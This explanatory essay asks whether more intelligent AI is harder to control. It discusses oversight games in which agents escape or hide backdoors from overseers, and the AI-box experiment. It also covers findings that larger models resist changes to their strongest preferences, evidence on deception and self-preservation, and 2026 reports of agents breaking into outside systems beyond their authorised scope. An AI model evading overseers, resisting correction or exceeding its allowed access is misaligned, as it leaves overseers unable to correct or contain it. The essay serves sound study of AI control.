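Small losses of control compound down a long chain of command. The economist Oliver Williamson used this in 1967 to help explain why firms don't grow without limit. If each level carries out 95% of what the level above intended, the fourth level down carries out about 81% of what the director wanted (0.95<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.81). Feedback can recover some of the loss, but reports to the director pass through the same four levels and can be distorted too.

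Managers at least have authority over everyone in the chain. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish three settings for AI agents by how much authority anyone has over the whole group:

- One organisation governs all the agents, as in an insurer's internal system for processing claims.
- Several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and agree on common rules.
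- Agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them.

From the second setting onwards, no single organisation can fix every problem, because some failures come from interactions between agents with different owners. These agents needn't be intelligent. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were asking enormous prices for a book about flies. One seller regularly set its price at about 0.998 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Either rule would have been harmless against a competitor with a fixed price, but together they raised both prices by about 27% each round, and the higher one reached more than $23 million before someone stepped in.

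### Are clever groups harder to steer than their members?

A large group can be more predictable than any of its members. Suppose each of 1,000 drivers has a 57% chance of taking the bridge each day, independently of the others. Nobody can be sure what a particular driver will do, but on about 19 days out of 20, between 54% and 60% of the drivers will take the bridge. A toll that slightly lowers each driver's probability of taking it will reduce the traffic quite reliably.

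This no longer holds when members copy one another. A whole group of cockroaches may end up under either of two shelters, and small early events can determine which. A controller who has studied only individuals may push the group in the wrong direction. *Conflictual influence of humidity during shelter selection of the American cockroach* (Calvo Martín, Nicolis and colleagues, 2019) found that lone cockroaches choose the wetter of two shelters, while groups choose the drier one.

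Copying gets the cockroaches all under one shelter without a leader, but it also let four robots change the whole group's choice. Similarly, people in the naming game were open to a committed minority because they were good at coordinating. In both cases, an ability that made the group more capable also gave outsiders a way to steer it.

The experiment with language models gives no sign that groups of more capable agents resist more. The highest threshold, 67%, was for Llama 2, the least advanced of the four models. This is weak evidence because it comes from only four models playing a game about letters, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if more intelligent groups were always harder to influence.

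Markets seem to be a better example of a group that is harder to control than its members. On 16 September 1992, the British government tried to keep the pound above an agreed minimum value against the German mark. It bought huge quantities of pounds, raised interest rates from 10% to 12% and announced a further rise to 15%. Traders kept selling, and by the evening the government had given up. It could easily have outspent almost any one of them, but together they had more money than it did, and betting against the pound became safer as more of them expected it to fall. Their success required shared expectations and a lot of money, but not a market-wide plan.

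Control works differently when a group can make decisions as a whole. A company might persuade its drivers one at a time to accept a worse bonus scheme, because none of them could gain much by refusing alone. If they form a union, it can compare their experiences, notice what the company is doing and call a strike. This makes it much harder for the company to impose terms on them. But the company can also negotiate with one representative instead of a thousand drivers, and if the union keeps its word, a single agreement may settle how they all work for the next year.

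## Does more intelligence mean less control?

A union makes drivers harder to pressure, but it also gives the company someone to bargain with, so a group that becomes more capable can become both harder and easier to control. This conflicts with the argument against control, whose conclusion is that the more intelligent an agent is, the less anyone can control it. Some defenders of this conclusion mean that control falls as an agent's own intelligence rises, whoever the controller is, and others mean that it falls as the gap in intelligence between agent and controller grows. Their opponents hold that control depends on the agent's goals and setting, and that intelligence alone doesn't reduce it. The table shows each view's predictions about control.

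| Change | If the agent's own intelligence matters | If the gap matters | If goals and setting matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent becomes more intelligent | Falls | Falls | Stays the same |
| Agent and controller become more intelligent by the same amount | Falls | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| The agent acquires a goal that conflicts with the controller's | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls |

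The views can also be combined. The gap might matter a lot when goals conflict, for instance, and hardly at all when they don't.

### Intelligence in itself

In *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, Rudnick (2019) quotes two writers who seem to think intelligence itself rules out control. Ray Kurzweil calls intelligence "inherently impossible to control". George Dyson proposes a law that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently. Rudnick agrees with their conclusion but complains that neither explains why it is true. Dyson's law would not be enough to show this, since people can control a horse without understanding how it works.

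Some increases in an agent's ability make it easier to control. Larger language models were easier to steer towards a given level of formality in the *GenCtrl* experiments, and a dispatcher can redirect a driver with one sentence that a dog would not understand.

A preprint, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, may seem to support the opposite view, because it claims that predictability falls once a system can choose its actions. It defines a quantity called bi-predictability:

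$$P = \frac{I(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}$$

Here *S* is the agent's present state, *A* its action and *S*′ the state that follows. The numerator is the information that the present state and the action give about the next state, and the denominator is the sum of the entropies of all three. Without an action, *P* can't exceed 0.5. Hafez and colleagues measured about 0.48 for a double pendulum, which takes no actions, and 0.33 for a trained program controlling a simulated running robot.

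But *P* doesn't measure how well an overseer can predict an agent. Suppose the cellar light is equally likely to be on or off, and nobody touches it. Its present state gives one bit of information about its next state, and the entropies of the two states add up to two bits, so *P* is 0.5. Now suppose an agent always turns the light off. The next state has no entropy, so the present state gives no information about it and *P* is 0, although the result is completely predictable.

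The experiment also compared a robot with a pendulum, rather than two agents of differing intelligence. Hafez and colleagues don't count current AI systems as intelligent, because they think an intelligent system must monitor how well it is learning and adapt. Their measurements may be more useful for controlling agents than for casting doubt on whether agents can be controlled. When they disturbed the simulated robot in 168 trials, a monitor based on *P* and related quantities detected 89% of the disturbances, while a monitor that tracked only the robot's reward detected 44%.

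### Outthinking the controller

Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from "a superior form of intelligence". He expects barriers to contain such an agent only temporarily, so he thinks people would probably have to shape its goals when designing it. He adds that an AI's effects grow with its capability, which makes partial control less tolerable.

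This last step is about how much control people need rather than how much they have. Suppose a controller succeeds in 999 cases out of 1,000 however capable the agent is, but each failure does a hundred times as much damage when the agent is more capable. The expected damage is then a hundred times as high, although control hasn't fallen. Yampolskiy could be right that more intelligent agents are more dangerous even if they are no harder to control.

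He also thinks the burden of proof lies with those who believe control is possible, because computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they try to solve it. He knows of no proof, or even rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable. Yudkowsky, whom he quotes, replies that anyone who calls it impossible is making a claim about every possible mind and every possible method, which a single counterexample would refute. Neither side has a proof, so the lack of one doesn't support either view.

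Rudnick claims to have a proof. Shortened, it runs:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than every human.
2. To control a superintelligence, someone must limit what it can do.
3. Anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do is at least as intelligent as it is.
4. So if a human controlled a superintelligence, that human would be at least as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition.

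The argument is valid, but its soundness depends almost entirely on the third step. That step is false as a general rule about intelligence, as Rudnick's own counterexample shows. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* is much less intelligent than an ant, but it invades the ant's muscles and makes it climb and bite a leaf at a height that suits the fungus. Rudnick therefore restricts the step to superintelligences. He admits that nobody knows why they should be different, but suggests that limits may stop working above some threshold of intelligence.

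He supports this mainly with a comparison to chess. No human can beat the program AlphaZero in a fair game, and he thinks that controlling a superintelligence would be like playing it on a board as large as the world, where the only rules are the laws of physics. But both sides in a chess game start with equal forces. A beginner who has learned the technique can checkmate AlphaZero if she has a king and a queen and it has only a king. An AI's designers choose its starting position, though their advantage may not last once it can act freely.

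Rudnick also cites an experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and communicated with a gatekeeper only by text. The gatekeeper would receive $10 for keeping him in. Yudkowsky ran the experiment twice and got out both times. The results are a good reason to distrust a gatekeeper who can open the box and has little to lose, but Yudkowsky is human, so they aren't evidence that superintelligence makes escape more likely.

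Rudnick considers two ways people might control a superintelligence without matching its intelligence. They could give it a goal while it is still no cleverer than they are, and it might keep that goal as it improves. Or it could consent to the limits they set. He argues that neither would be "significant" control, which has to last as long as the superintelligence does. A cosmic ray could flip a bit in its memory and change its goal, or it could withdraw its consent.

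A cosmic ray could also flip a bit in a tic-tac-toe program, so by this standard nobody controls any computer, and a more intelligent controller would do no better. Rudnick's standard is something like Haider's complete control, which a single possible exception rules out.

Being more intelligent than every human doesn't by itself mean being impossible for humans to limit. The third step adds that claim, so the argument does more than restate its definition. If the third step is a claim about the world, it needs evidence that Rudnick doesn't have. If he instead makes it part of what "superintelligence" means, the conclusion is true by definition. But then a machine that outthinks everyone and still can't get through a locked door isn't a superintelligence, and people would still want to know whether they could control it.

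Even if the proof worked, it would support only the view that the gap in intelligence between the controller and the agent matters, because Rudnick accepts that an even more intelligent being could control a superintelligence.

### An AI with successors of its own

A superintelligence that wanted to build a better AI would also have to control something more capable than itself. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, uses an economic model to argue that this might hold it back. In the model, the stronger of two agents can take everything the weaker one has. Switching on an AI creates a control problem if three conditions hold:

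- The AI's interests differ from those of whoever switched it on.
- It wants more resources than that agent and all weaker agents hold.
- It is more powerful than that agent.

Gans considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. He assumes that it can't become more powerful by itself, and would have to switch on another AI that specialises in gaining power. The specialist would use every resource, including the paperclip maker's own, to gain more power, leaving none for making paperclips. The paperclip maker foresees this and never switches the specialist on. The paperclip maker therefore remains too weak to take anything by force and has to trade for what it needs, so in the model people are no worse off for having built it.

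The result holds only if the specialist is almost certain to keep everything it seizes. Suppose the paperclip maker can make 1,000 paperclips through trade, and a specialist could seize enough material for a million. If there is a 1% chance that the specialist hands the material over, switching it on is worth 10,000 paperclips on average. The paperclip maker leaves the specialist off only if the chance is below 0.1%.

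Gans discusses two further objections. An AI might be better than people at giving its successors the goals it wants them to have, though he sees no clear reason to expect this. It might also improve itself without creating a separate successor to fear. This second objection seems more serious, since a program that edits itself may not produce anything it would regard as a rival, but Gans leaves it to AI researchers and philosophers.

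None of the three conditions involves intelligence. In the model, the paperclip maker switches on a research AI however intelligent it is, because research gives the AI no power to take anything. Intelligence is a problem only if it brings power and the two agents' interests conflict.

### Weak overseers and strong agents

If a superintelligence could control a slightly more capable successor, people might also be able to control an AI slightly more capable than themselves, and then use it to control the next one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how well this would work. They had language models play four games in which an agent tries to get past an overseer, and measured how the results changed with each side's general ability.

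They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the agent's rating in a game is *E*<sub>A</sub> and the overseer's is *E*<sub>O</sub>, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_A-E_O)/400}}$$

An overseer has a 50% chance of beating an agent with the same rating, and about a 9% chance if the agent is rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an agent whose general rating was 400 points higher, using the best number of intermediate models.

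| Game | The agent's task | As models became more capable | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers while killing them off | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Convince a judge of an assigned answer | Only overseers improved | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a program | Agents improved much faster than overseers | 10.0% |
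| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Only overseers improved | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The other figures are worryingly low for anyone who hopes to supervise a much more capable system this way.

But the effect of the gap varied between games. In Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better, but more capable agents did hardly any better. In Backdoor Code, more capable agents won more often because more of their hidden faults worked, not because the working faults were harder to detect.

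The estimates are also quite uncertain. The 14 models covered a range of only 274 points, so a gap of 400 lies outside the data. The agents tried to escape or deceive because their prompts told them to, and describing an escape in a game is much easier than carrying one out.

Engels and colleagues also worked out when intermediate overseers help. Suppose general ability and skill at the game rise together point for point, an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an agent of equal general ability, and people want to oversee an agent 800 points above their best trusted model. If the trusted model oversees the agent directly, it is 400 points behind in the game and succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each overseer is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time, so all four succeed about 33% of the time (0.76<sup>4</sup>).

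If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, a single step succeeds only 1% of the time, and extra steps lower the odds further. So designers who can't shrink the gap in ability can still improve their chances by choosing a form of oversight that favours the overseer.

A good chance of success may not be enough if people have to succeed repeatedly. Engels and colleagues point out that if any failure means losing control permanently, the chance of still being in control shrinks with every round. If the chance of failure is 1% each round, the chance of still being in control falls below half after 69 rounds.

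### More capable agents make different mistakes

Oversight games assume that the agent consistently tries to get past the overseer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether language models fail in such a consistent way or more at random. They divided a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. A driver who is always ten minutes late has only bias, while one who is equally likely to be ten minutes early or ten minutes late has only variance. The average squared error is 100 for both. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

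The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question, from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. But even on the same question, longer answers were more incoherent than shorter ones, although about as many were correct.

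Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. When Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a simple optimisation procedure, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. The models seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

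A more incoherent model can still be more reliable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 20 and a variance of 20, and a large one has 3 and 7. Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, rises from 50% to 70%, but the variance itself falls by almost two thirds. The result therefore describes what kind of failure to expect, and doesn't mean that larger models are less predictable overall.

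Random errors are hard to predict individually but fairly easy to reduce. Averaging *E* independent answers divides the variance by *E*, so averaging four answers from the large model would cut its variance from 7 to 1.75. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect with o4-mini. However, a controller can't average irreversible actions, such as making a payment or deleting a file.

They expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. But their main tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the training goals matched those tasks reasonably well. They warn that if developers train a model towards the wrong goal, bias could come to dominate as the model improves.

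### Accepting a change of values

An agent that consistently pursues a wrong goal is easier to correct if it doesn't mind having the goal changed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested how language models value changes to their own preferences. The researchers had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. They then described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and measured how much it valued those futures.

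For example, a model might slightly prefer tea to coffee and strongly prefer peace to war. Its corrigibility score is low if it is much more averse to a future in which it prefers war than to one in which it prefers coffee. Scores fell as models became larger, so larger models were less inclined to accept changes to their strongest preferences.

That would add to the problem in the off-switch game, where a better-informed agent has less reason to defer. But these were preferences about imagined futures, and the study doesn't claim that present models resist changes to their values. Designers may also want a model to dislike some reversals, since few would want one that didn't mind coming to prefer war. Nor did a model's attitude to changing its values prevent researchers from changing some of them. The study reports a preliminary method for rewriting a model's preferences to match those of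 a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias.

In a less worrying trend, more capable models were generally more averse to gaining power through physical force, with some exceptions.

*Utility Engineering* also found that larger models' choices fit a single, consistent set of preferences better than smaller models' choices do. This is compatible with the results on incoherent errors because the two studies measured different things. A model can have stable preferences between short descriptions and still make erratic mistakes during a long task.

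### Capability, goals and scope

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, some of those environments will include a controller trying to stop the agent. So when the agent's goals conflict with the controller's, more intelligence means, almost by definition, more ability to get past the controller. When the agent wants its controller to succeed, the same ability makes control easier. A delivery company benefits from a driver's intelligence if the driver wants the parcels to arrive, but not if the driver wants to steal them. Greater intelligence therefore threatens control mostly when goals conflict, and control depends on how reliably people can prevent such conflicts, or limit what an agent can do when they fail.

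Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, make a related argument in a theoretical preprint. They treat capability and controllability as separate conditions, so a system can meet either without the other. Following Ashby's law, they require supervision to match the variety of the system's behaviour. If the system has *M* possible kinds of task and can handle a share *S* of them, the cost of supervision is proportional to

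$$\log_2(1+MS)$$

Since *S* can't exceed 1, log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *M*) sets an upper limit on the cost, however capable the system becomes. Li and Lu conclude that this limit depends on the scope people give a system, not on its capability. Increasing the scope from a thousand kinds of task to a million would roughly double the limit.

The conclusion follows partly from the definitions, because anything new that a system learns to do outside its original tasks counts as an increase in scope. People also tend to give more capable systems wider scope, and such systems may be better at widening it themselves. The distinction between intelligence and scope is still useful in practice, because a company that can't make an agent less intelligent after buying it can still deny it access to the warehouse.

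In the model, supervision can also collapse. Once it no longer covers what the system does, it weakens faster, and restoring it takes much more effort than maintaining it would have. Li and Lu say that nobody has measured both of their conditions in a deployed system, so the framework remains untested.

### The evidence in 2026

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 recent studies for evidence of eight properties that could help an AI escape its developers' control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and produced results that would apply outside the laboratory.

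They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, but it was often unclear whether a model was pursuing a goal or following a pattern that its prompt suggested. The only two studies of autonomous replication, in which an AI copies itself without help, had opposite results.

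The rating for situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was "weakly implausible", even though models can often tell when someone is testing them. The strongest study in the review found evidence against it, and the studies that found evidence for it couldn't rule out that models were repeating what they had memorised. More generous scoring could have changed the rating to "weakly plausible".

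None of the studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed scored highly on whether its results would apply in real use. Uuk and colleagues think such evidence may be impossible to get responsibly for the most dangerous properties, because a realistic test could itself do harm. Their review covered only systems available up to mid-2025. It left out systems that behave unpredictably without seeking power, and Hägele and colleagues expect failures close to this kind. The review therefore can't establish whether control falls as intelligence rises, though Uuk and colleagues note that several of the properties seem to be increasing.

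In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had acted outside their authorised scope, in some cases breaking into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies paused some training or testing, and OpenAI paused again in September after further incidents.

These incidents involved both the agents' intelligence and engineering mistakes. The break-ins by Anthropic's agents happened during misconfigured tests, and a correct configuration might have prevented them. But a much less capable agent in the same tests would probably have done no harm, because it couldn't have broken into anything. Greater capability made the companies' ordinary engineering mistakes more harmful.

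If the problem is mainly engineering, agents of the same ability should stay within their scope once developers have fixed the faults. If intelligence itself sets the limit, each new fix should fail sooner than the last as agents improve, however careful the engineers are. We can't tell which is true from a few months of incidents, especially as the companies were changing both their agents and their safeguards during that time.
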